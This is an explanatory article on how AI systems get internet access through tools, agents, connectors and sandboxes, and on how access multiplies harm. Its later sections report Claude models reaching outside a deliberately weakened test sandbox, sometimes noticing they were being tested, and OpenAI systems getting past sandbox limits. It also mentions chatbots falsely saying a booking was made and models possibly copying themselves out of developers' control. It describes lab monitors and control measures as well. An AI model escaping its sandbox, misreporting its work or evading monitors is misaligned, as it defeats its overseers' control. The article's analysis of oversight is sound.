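# Are AI systems connected to the internet, and what does access mean for the harm they can do?

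## What it means for an AI system to be connected to the internet

Most widely used AI products can now reach the internet. Since February 2025, anyone has been able to search the web without an account through ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). Some products can also open websites, fill in forms or send email for their users. The model inside such a product can do none of this alone. A model is a trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers (its weights), that turns an input into an output. For a language model, both are mostly text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced ChatGPT's first tools, says that a language model can only "emit text" out of the box, and that another process is needed to follow any instructions in that text.

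Ordinary software passes the person's words to the model and then does something with the output, such as printing it on a screen or running a search with it. An AI system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions around it. Internet access belongs to the whole system, so the same model can be part of one system that searches the web and another that only prints text.

### Four meanings of "connected"

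In the months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI stated on its website that "ChatGPT is not connected to the internet", a sentence quoted in the Observer-Reporter's *Can ChatGPT discuss current events*. "Connected" has several meanings, and the statement was true in the one OpenAI intended, even though people could use the chatbot only over the internet and its model had learned from text taken from the internet.

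Sometimes "connected" refers to training. Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the web before a cutoff date, which was September 2021 for early ChatGPT. Such a model can describe a newspaper's website in detail without being able to open it. OpenAI directs developers who need newer information to a separate search tool that they can add to the model.

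Being connected to the internet sometimes means only that people use the chatbot online. The model runs on a server in a data centre, which receives a person's question and sends back an answer. This connection lets the model's output reach only that person's screen. A model small enough to run on a laptop works just as well without an internet connection.

The other two meanings concern what the system itself can do. A system has read access when its software can fetch information from outside, for example from the live internet, meaning real websites as they are at that moment rather than stored copies or simulations. It has write access when it can change something outside, such as by sending a message, submitting a form, buying a ticket, running a program on another machine or deleting a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, similarly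 distinguishes tools that bring in fresh data, such as current prices, from tools that perform "actions with side effects", such as sending an email or updating a record.

A developer can let an AI system read web pages without letting it submit forms, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's first browser. OpenAI restricted the browser to GET requests, the kind a web browser sends when it asks for a page. The company said that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some kinds of safety risk. Even a GET request reaches somebody's server, and the page's contents enter the system, including any text written to mislead an AI. Read access can also extend to private material. Another of the 2023 tools searched a user's own files, notes and emails, and OpenAI considered privacy the main risk because the tool had no outside effects.

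### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* illustrates this with a question about the weather in Paris.

1. The software sends the model the question together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain words and the details that the tool needs. This list has one entry, a weather tool that needs a location.
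2. The model's output, in place of an answer, is a request containing the name of the weather tool and the word "Paris".
3. The software reads the request, checks that it fits an available tool, and runs the code behind that tool, which may contact a weather service over the internet.
4. The result, 25 degrees Celsius, goes back to the model along with everything that came before: the question, the tool list and the model's own request.
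5. The model writes a sentence giving the temperature in Paris. If it needs something more, it writes another request and the software goes round again.

Nothing inside the model connects to the network. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." When the weather service replies, the software runs the model a second time on a longer text, and the model does not keep a connection open in the meantime.

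An agent is an AI system that repeats this loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Companies that tried an early version of Claude's computer control, for example, gave it tasks that required dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024).

The model cannot see how a tool works. Anthropic explains that Claude receives the tool's description and its result, but never the code that runs in between. If a tester replaces the live web with stored copies of pages, the model can detect the switch only from the text it receives.

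It also matters whose computer runs the code. Anthropic's own servers can search the web and fetch pages, and they may run several searches, up to a fixed number of rounds, before the customer's software gets a reply. But Anthropic says the vast majority of Claude's tool calls go to code that customers wrote and run themselves. Computer control works the same way. The developer supplies the machine and sends the model pictures of the screen, or, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) put it in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, "You provide the computer." So in most cases someone other than the company that trained the model decides what actions the model's output can trigger.

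People can limit the loop at several points, starting with the tool list. A system without an email tool cannot send email, whatever text the model produces. In one piece of OpenAI's sample code, a request for a tool the program does not recognize causes an error. A developer can also leave a tool on the list but block it for a particular turn.

The natural place for permissions is between the model's request and its execution. A permission limits how the system may use something it has, for example by allowing it only to read, or to act only after a person approves.

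An AI system's internet access also depends on where it runs the code it writes. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. In 2023, ChatGPT's code interpreter ran the model's programs in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

Safeguards are protections that a developer adds around a model in use. Many are classifiers, programs that sort requests or actions into allowed and prohibited. Others monitor the whole loop. Operator, an agent with its own web browser described in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), had a second model that watched for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task.

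Some of these limits are firmer than others. A browser that can only fetch pages will not submit a form, even if the model's output calls for it. An approval step can be weaker, because it may depend only on the model's training. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which announced Operator's successor, says the company trained the system to ask for permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase. If approval depends on training alone, the model can fail to ask, either by mistake or because a web page has misled it. A developer can make the limit firmer by building the approval into the software, so that the purchase cannot go through without a click.

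### One request in three set-ups

Suppose that a person types "find and book me a table for Friday".

A chat-only system answers from the model's training. Asked to book a table, it can name restaurants, though some may have closed since the training cutoff, and draft a message for the person to send. It might also say that the table is booked. OpenAI (2022) warned at ChatGPT's launch that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers, and this would be one of them, because no restaurant has received a request and the person still has to make the booking.

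With web search, the model's first output is likely to be a search request. The software fetches the results, the model requests a page or two, and the person gets a few restaurants that are open on Friday, with links. The pages may also show free tables. The person still has to make the booking, and will probably notice on the restaurant's own site if the system has misread the opening hours.

An agent with a browser and a payment card can complete a booking. It opens a booking site, and after each action the software returns a screenshot of the page, which the model uses to produce the next click or keystroke. The agent selects 7:30, enters a name and phone number, and reaches a page that requires a deposit, which it can pay with the card.

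What an AI agent can do on a booking site depends on its permissions. OpenAI's Operator, whose partners included the booking service OpenTable, had the user take over to enter payment details and collected no screenshots while the user typed. It was also supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order. Another developer could build an agent with stored card details and no approval step, so the user might first learn of a booking from the confirmation email. If that agent had misread the date, the user would already have paid a deposit for a table on the wrong day.

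The same model could be used in all three set-ups. The agent needs more skill because it has to complete more steps without a mistake, but its access to the card comes from a decision by whoever built the system.

### How chatbots gained web access

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview at the end of November 2022. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, the chatbot declined questions about current topics, saying it had no internet access. OpenAI had already built a research system called WebGPT that read from the web, and the AI laboratory DeepMind had a chatbot, Sparrow, that looked things up online. DeepMind chose not to release Sparrow, for what The Decoder called security reasons.

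Plugins followed on 23 March 2023, at first for a small group from a waiting list. OpenAI offered the read-only browser, the offline code interpreter, and links to outside services such as Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable, which let ChatGPT take limited actions at a user's request. OpenAI therefore announced read and write access at the same time. Its testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails.

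OpenAI began testing web browsing with paying ChatGPT subscribers on 12 May 2023, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. It switched the feature off on 3 July because browsing could give users the full text of a web page if they asked for it. Fortune (2023) described the fault as bypassing paywalls and privacy settings. Browsing came back on 27 September and left beta on 17 October. (Fortune puts the first release in June, which is when the feature reached the mobile app.) Meanwhile, people could also get current information from the web through Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. OpenAI released ChatGPT's present search feature on 31 October 2024 and extended it to people without an account three months later.

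By then AI companies had begun to let models operate a computer through its screen. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released "computer use" to developers as a public beta, which let Claude view screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. It failed most tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, completing 14.9% from screenshots alone and 22.0% when given more steps. OpenAI released a similar tool, Operator, to Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025.

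On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator, its browsing agent, into ChatGPT agent, which combined a browser with a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) and links to accounts such as Gmail. OpenAI called this the first time that users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web. That seems to conflict with the plugins of 2023, unless OpenAI meant the method. Plugins worked through interfaces that each company had set up for them, while the agent could use almost any website through the same buttons and text fields as a person. Since September 2026 some subscribers have also had "dots", OpenAI's name for agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computers.

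### Chat services, connected systems and offline research

Sorting AI systems by how they are deployed helps answer questions about harm. In a public chat service, the model's text reaches a person and has no further effect unless that person acts on it. Systems with tools and web access can fetch information from the live internet, and some can change things there. A product can switch from one type to the other between messages, as ChatGPT does when a user turns on its agent mode.

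Offline research systems are less familiar to the public. Developers and outside testers run models in sandboxes, which are environments meant to have no route to the live internet, to train them or to run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations often take place before release, with some safeguards switched off so that testers can see what the model is capable of without them. The model may have many tools, including a terminal, stored files and imitation websites, as long as they all stay inside the sandbox.

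The code interpreter of 2023 was a small public example of the same arrangement. OpenAI first offered this type of tool fully offline, but its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the terminal in ChatGPT agent as having "limited network access". "Offline" describes how the builders of an environment intended and configured it to work, but whether a program inside can reach an outside computer depends on all the software and settings along the boundary.

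## Which AI systems are connected today, and to what

As of early December 2026, hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that can read the live internet, and a much smaller group uses agents that can also change things there. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its September developer conference, reports a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. That could cover all of OpenAI's products, but chief executive Sam Altman gave the same number on stage for ChatGPT alone, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). ChatGPT Work and Codex, two products that run on OpenAI's agent software, together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to a Chinese report, 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). That is about 3% of the total, but the share of people who use agents could be higher because ChatGPT also has its own agent mode.

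The table shows the usual arrangement for nine types of system. Individual products differ, and some belong in more than one row.

| Type of system | Can it read the live internet? | Can it change things there? | Whose accounts does it use? | Usual safeguards | Who watches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service with search | Yes | No, beyond requesting pages | The chat company's | Filters on questions and answers | The company, mostly by software |
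| Model behind a programming interface | If the customer adds a tool | If the customer adds a tool | The customer's | The developer's filters, the customer's limits on tools | The developer's software sees requests, the customer sees results |
| Connector to mail, files or company systems | Mostly private data | Often | The user's or employer's | Read-only settings, approval for some actions | The user or the employer |
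| Browser or computer-use agent | Yes | Yes | The user's | Approval for payments and logins, in some products | The user, if present, and sometimes a second model |
| Coding agent with a command line | Usually | Usually | The programmer's | Approval of commands, sandboxes, classifiers | The programmer |
| Model run locally | If the owner adds a tool | If the owner adds a tool | The owner's | Whatever the owner sets up | The owner |
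| Network cut off from the internet | No | No, only inside the network | The institution's | Separation from outside networks, control of who gets in | The institution |
| Internal deployment at a developer | Not public in detail | Company systems, and otherwise not public in detail | The developer's | Monitoring before or after each action | The developer |
| Training or evaluation environment | Not if sealed as intended | Not if sealed as intended | Test accounts | Sandbox, with some model safeguards off | The developer or an outside tester |

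### Chat services and programming interfaces

Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said that use of ChatGPT's search feature had nearly tripled in a year. OpenAI did not give the number of searches, so the figure does not show how many conversations involve the web. When ChatGPT searches, OpenAI's service requests the pages without using the user's own accounts.

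Staufer, Feng and colleagues warn in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) that ChatGPT users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the conversation, because agent mode shares a window with ordinary chat. The index describes 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, based on public documents and emails with developers.

Businesses mostly reach a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI's APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute earlier in 2026 (a token is a word or part of a word). Customers supply most of the tools a model can use through an API, so they largely determine what its output can affect. In September OpenAI added computer control to its Agents API, a service for building agents, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of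 OpenAI's annual conference.

An AI developer sees only part of what its model does in customers' software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Anthropic's staff could not inspect the calls for privacy reasons, so Claude classified them. The company could not tell whether a customer's software carried out the calls, so a financial trade ordered by Claude might have been real or part of a simulation. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were tests. It also could not see whether a person on the customer's side reviewed Claude's output before the software acted on it.

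### Connectors to mail, files and company systems

A connector is a ready-made link between an AI system and an account or database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024 for describing tools to AI systems. An MCP server is a small program that lists its tools and carries out requests to use them. Any compatible agent can use those tools through the same loop as in the weather example. The Agent Index found that 20 of its 30 agents supported MCP.

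An MCP server usually offers several tools. A calendar server might have one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them, so a user who wants only the listing tool needs a permission that blocks the other.

An AI system can also have more than one way into the same account. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of a person's Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach it if the user turns on the Drive connector, gives it a browser and the Google password, or gives it a way to run code and an access key. Turning off the connector therefore closes only one of the three routes.

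Thirteen of the 30 agents in the Index are business platforms, on which a company builds agents for tasks such as sales or customer support. Agents on HubSpot's Breeze, a typical example, work mainly with the records and tools of the company that built them, which limits what they can do elsewhere. By default, the person who sets up an agent must approve its actions, but an agent that starts automatically, such as when a record changes, can run in the background without approval.

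Staufer and colleagues found six platforms, including OpenAI's AgentKit, whose agents could start in response to an event such as an incoming email and finish without anyone involved. 赛博禅心 reported that in September 2026 OpenAI also began letting events from MCP servers trigger automated tasks. If an agent starts when an email arrives, a stranger can start it by sending one, but can't necessarily control what it does.

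### Agents that use a browser

A browser agent can reach anything its user could reach by clicking, including sites where the user is logged in. The products differ in how much they ask for the user's approval. ChatGPT agent, for instance, asks at a checkout. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, works on its own once it has started, and the Index found no published safety evaluation of it.

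Four agents in the Index asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five offered some way for the user to watch the agent live during critical actions. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent.

Many agents look like ordinary people to the websites they visit, so site owners may not notice them. The Index found six that identify themselves as a normal Chrome browser, and only seven whose developers publish stable details that let sites recognise them. ChatGPT agent was the only one that attached a digital signature to each request so that a site could check where it came from. Perplexity has argued that an assistant fetching pages for a user works "just like a human assistant". Amazon threatened to sue because Perplexity's browser, Comet, did not identify itself.

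OpenAI's dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, each have their own cloud computer and can also use the user's computer if the user allows it, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). In the article's example, someone preparing a product launch hears in the evening that a rival has released something similar and phones the dot, which revises the launch plan overnight. Requiring the user to approve each action would defeat the purpose of such a product, so its safety depends more on limits set in advance and on automatic monitoring.

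### Coding agents

A coding agent works through a terminal, usually on a programmer's computer or a rented machine. Unless someone restricts it, it can do most things the programmer can do there, such as deleting files, downloading other people's code and sending changes to a live website. Anthropic analysed a sample of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

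By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn this off. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

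Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption usually comes after the agent has acted. Although it can stop a long task from going further in the wrong direction, it can't undo a command that has already deleted a database. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, which gives the user much more time to look away.

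Some developers try to reduce the number of approvals without removing them entirely. The coding tool Cursor runs many commands without approval because they are on a permitted list or run in a sandbox. A classifier reviews most of the rest and allows or blocks each one. Cursor's maker says that only a small share of actions need this review. An agent with such a filter can still reach anything the permitted commands can reach, so its access depends on the list as much as on the classifier.

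### Models on private machines and isolated networks

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. It has no internet access at first, but whoever runs it can give it the same tools as a commercial agent, including MCP servers. The developer can't see what the model then does or switch it off. The section on access decisions discusses who should publish weights given these limits.

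An agent's software can run on a laptop while its model runs in a data centre. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index have open-source software, which people can install and alter themselves. But nearly all 30 rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose weights stay with their developers. A person who runs such an agent at home is therefore usually sending every step to a data centre, where the model's developer can apply its own filters. When the model also runs on the person's own computer, its developer has no record of these steps, and totals like ChatGPT's weekly users don't include this use.

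Governments can run models on isolated networks too. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, which is separated from the public internet by what is often called an air gap.

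An air gap changes who can supervise the model. OpenAI normally runs its models on servers that it can monitor and update. On an isolated network, staff must bring in new versions and apply safeguards locally, and the institution must monitor the model. If someone gives the model tools, it may still be able to read files or run programs on other computers on the network, which could hold far more sensitive material than those in an ordinary office. The air gap prevents the model from sending anything to a public website, but a person can still read its answers and act on them.

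### How many tools can change things

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools, dating from November 2024 to February 2026, from 19,388 public MCP servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into tools that fetch information, tools that help the agent reason, and tools that change something outside the agent, which Stein calls action tools. Fourteen people checked samples of 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

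| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches information | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Helps the agent reason | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Changes something | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools made up 27% of downloads at the start of the period and 65% at the end. Among servers from registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%. Yet action tools were only about a third of published tools. The difference comes largely from the popularity of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

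These numbers are better evidence of the direction of change than of its exact size. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download does not show that anyone used the tool. The method also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, so a person who downloads a server with nine action tools and one reading tool adds nine to the action count, even if they only ever read. The sample leans towards programmers, since servers mainly for software and IT work made up 90% of downloads. It mostly leaves out the ready-made connectors inside chatbots, which office workers are more likely to use.

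"Action" also includes things that don't change anything on the internet, such as editing a file on the user's own disk or running code in a sandbox. So the 65% is not the share of agents that can send messages or spend money. Some clearly can, though. Stein counted 47 servers with tools for making payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

The total number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000 over the same 13 months. AI is speeding this up. Of the new servers published in February 2026, 62% showed signs that a coding agent had helped write them. An agent that can write a working tool may not need a public one, and the tools it writes for itself would not be included in counts like Stein's.

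Anthropic measured what agents did rather than which tools they had, and found that only 0.8% of the API calls it sampled appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these ratings from the text it could see. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex.

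The two results are consistent. Changing a line of code is an action, but a programmer can usually undo it. Coding also takes many small steps, and nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, so the average mostly describes that work. Even so, 0.8% of nearly a million calls is about 8,000 irreversible actions, if they were real. Neither study reports the share of sessions in which an agent changed something on the live internet, which would answer the question most directly.

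### Agents inside AI companies

Developers also use their models inside the company, sometimes months before release, a practice called internal deployment. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform.

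Anthropic says an automatic monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor assessed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automated checks and passes about 50 to people.

A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything they should not, or that the monitor misses things, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which. People see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so whether they see the most serious ones depends heavily on how well the automated checks rank them.

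According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher in October 2026 used agents worth $2,400 a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. The post also reports that agents working without help succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved starting one. These rates measure skill, but they also imply access, because an agent can start a training run only if it can send commands to the computers that do the training.

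Researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI pieced together a picture of a typical leading developer from public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In that picture, the developer's AI agents can reach the systems that serve customers, the research software and possibly the systems that train and test future models, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026).

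That article, published in June, describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as monitoring sessions after they ended. OpenAI's monitoring covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes. Anthropic later said that it checks every action beforehand, so it seems either to have added this check over the summer or not to have mentioned it in its earlier public documents. The difference is substantial for an agent with write access, which could easily delete or send something within half an hour.

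### Training and evaluation environments

In a sealed environment, the developer or tester usually gives the model fake accounts, so it can try to send an email or break into a server without affecting anyone. Some research systems also had real web access until developers began to withdraw it in 2026.

It can be hard to tell from outside which systems are in such an environment. Some testers use the same public API as paying customers, so Anthropic could not separate tests from real activity in its sample.

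OpenAI disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which its systems got past sandbox restrictions. The section on research systems that reached outside computers covers these incidents.

### What developers have not made public

Even for products on sale, much of the information is missing. The Agent Index has eight entries on safety for each of its 30 agents, 240 in all, and found no public information for 135 of them. Developers documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine agents. The Agent Index invited every company to correct its entries, and four gave substantive comments. An empty entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing, since a company may have one it does not describe, but a customer comparing two products has no way to check.

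The Index leaves out systems that companies use only internally, and less information is available about those. Anthropic's September figures give the number of agents and how often the monitor stops them, but neither these figures nor OpenAI's spending figures list the networks, passwords and outside services that the agents can use. With 30,000 agents running at once, it would matter a good deal whether each can reach only a copy of some code or can also send data to any address on the internet.

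The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also found no public record of a named person or team responsible for keeping access rules up to date, or with the power to pause or restrict a model. Each company may well have someone who does both. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires large developers to assess and report catastrophic risks from internal use, but outsiders cannot see who does this.

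*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work within the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk staff.

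Such evaluators could find out what internal agents can reach, though the public might not learn all of it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did one investigation inside Anthropic, into how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The published version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risks, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

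## How access changes what a capable model can do

An agent with a bank login can do more damage than a chatbot without one, but how much more depends on the model. A weak model might never get through the bank's payment form, while a strong one might complete it every time and very rarely pay the wrong person. It helps to compare such systems by what the model could do at most, what it can do with the access it has, and what it tends to do.

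### Capability, affordances and tendency

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, separated these questions for people who check AI systems for dangers. They use the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. Internet access is an affordance, and so is a payment card, a tool for running code, or a screen with a person reading it. The framework uses "capability" in three senses:

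- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if it had any affordances it needed. A trained chatbot on a disk that nobody loads still has the absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are what a system can do now, with the affordances it has. A model that could browse the web has no contextual capability to do so until someone connects it.
- Reachable capabilities also include what a system could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. In the paper's example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can still reach the answer if it can browse to an online calculator.

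A new affordance increases a system's contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute ones. Offline training on a fixed collection of text may greatly increase absolute capabilities while the model can still do nothing except predict text.

The framework treats propensities, or tendencies, separately. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, usually refused to write harmful material, but users who got around the refusals showed that it could. Tendencies are harder to measure than capabilities. One success in any setting proves that a system can do something, but testers need a representative sample of the situations it will meet to learn how often it will do it.

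*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that both too much and too little of a tendency can be harmful. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

Refusals also make capability harder to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that refuses has not tried, so its refusal does not show whether it could succeed. Anthropic therefore used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to test how well it could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

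A new model can be more capable than its predecessor but less likely to go outside its sandbox. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also tested the models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by going outside it. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also suggested more often than earlier Claude models that the situation might be a test, so the 3.1% figure is a less reliable guide to its behaviour in real use.

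The word "capability" does not always have these meanings. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses it for the actions an agent can carry out with its tools, which is close to the contextual sense above. So a claim that one agent has more capabilities than another may mean that it has a better model or only more tools.

### Deployment context and permissions

Two systems with the same model and the same tools can still differ in how much damage a mistake would do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) account for this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report on how people could lose control of advanced AI. They say researchers do not agree on which capabilities or tendencies would lead to such a loss, or at what level. They therefore advise governments to start with what people can already limit: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

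A system's deployment context is what it is for and where it runs. A system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps to select targets both run in a military environment, but a malfunction in the targeting system could do far more harm. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions in high-stakes contexts have worse consequences, and that there may be little time to stop a failure from spreading to other systems. They don't claim that malfunctions are necessarily more likely in these contexts.

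To act, a system needs both an affordance and the permission to use it. It may be able to open a social media site and read posts without having permission to publish any. Permission to publish has no effect if the system can't reach the site. Some affordances can help a system gain others. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their login details can give itself more computing power or broader permissions.

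For each affordance, the playbook recommends asking whether the task needs it and what could result from each action it allows. Whoever runs the system should then grant it only the permissions its job requires, which is a long-established rule in computer security.

### Multiplying the factors

These distinctions fit into a simple formula for the harm to expect from one kind of harmful action over a given period:

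expected harm = number of uses × chance that the system attempts the action in one use × chance that the attempt succeeds, given its access × damage from one success

Suppose a large company uses an AI system to handle its suppliers' bills, and the harmful action is a payment to the wrong account. An attempt is any model output that calls for the harmful action, whether because of a mistake, a malicious user or a misleading web page. The table gives invented numbers for one month for three systems that use the same model.

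| Factor (invented numbers) | Chat-only system | Read-only system | Agent with accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of an attempt in one use | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Damage from one success | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm in the month | $250 | $500 | $30,000 |

With the chat-only system, an employee pastes in a bill, reads the answer and makes the payment. Most employees notice a strange account number, so few wrong recommendations lead to a loss.

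Read access lets the system compare the bill with the supplier's website. In this example, that halves the rate of wrong recommendations, although forged websites could raise it again. But employees check answers less carefully when they include links, so a wrong answer is more likely to go unnoticed. They also use the system more because it is more helpful, and the expected harm doubles.

The agent makes payments itself, so most wrong ones go through unless the bank stops them. It can work overnight, so it gets used more, and it may repeat an error several times before anyone notices, which increases the damage. Each use also takes more steps, any of which can go wrong, so the chance that a use leads to an attempted wrong payment goes back up to 0.1%.

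The agent's expected harm is 120 times that of the chat-only system, because the chance of success is 12 times as high, the number of uses is 5 times as high and the damage is twice as great. An approval step that reduced the chance of success to 10% would lower the expected harm to $5,000, provided that employees read what they approve.

A better model would affect more than one row. It would probably make fewer mistakes, and so fewer accidental attempts, but it would also be better at completing payments that criminals order. Whether total losses rise or fall depends on whether accidents or crimes cause most of them.

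Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one universal measure of risk hides differences between routes to harm. For example, people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. Applying the formula separately to each kind of harm avoids some of this problem. The formula also gives only an average. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $250 million has the same expected harm, $250, as the chat-only system, but most companies would worry about it much more.

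### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors do not rise and fall together. Suppose an agent works equally often with accounts holding $100 and accounts holding $10,000, and every attempted theft empties the account. Thieves attempt a theft in 0.1% of uses on average. The average account holds $5,050, so multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $5.05 per use.

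But thieves prefer accounts with more money. If the rate of attempts is 0.01% for the small accounts and 0.19% for the large ones, the average is still 0.1%, but the expected loss is about $9.50. That is about $4.45 more than if the rate were the same for both, and the difference is the covariance between attempts and damage, a measure of how much the two vary together.

Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to give more capable systems more affordances, more permissions and more sensitive work, because those systems can do more with them. Improving a model could then increase the number of uses, the chance of success and the damage at the same time.

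Sharkey and colleagues draw capability and affordances as separate axes because a developer can change either without changing the other. They add that the two may become correlated when capability is very high. Thieves have more reason to steal the most capable models, and those models may be better able to copy themselves out of the developer's control. Either way, the model could gain affordances its developer never intended.

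Tools can also do more together than any of them can alone. A tool that reads a company's files and one that posts to a public website might each seem acceptable, but an agent with both could publish the files. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) argues mathematically that a safety check can fail if it relies on a chart of what each ability leads to by itself, because such a chart cannot represent these combinations. A company that approves its agent's tools one at a time could miss the same risks.

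### The same model with different tools and software

Testers can measure part of the effect of access by running the same model in different set-ups. Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. A reader listed these scores in Hacker News' *System Card*, a discussion of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

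The tools therefore removed about 13% of the model's errors. Tools on this test usually include code execution as well as web search, so web search alone may account for less. Some of the gain could also come from the model finding the test's questions online.

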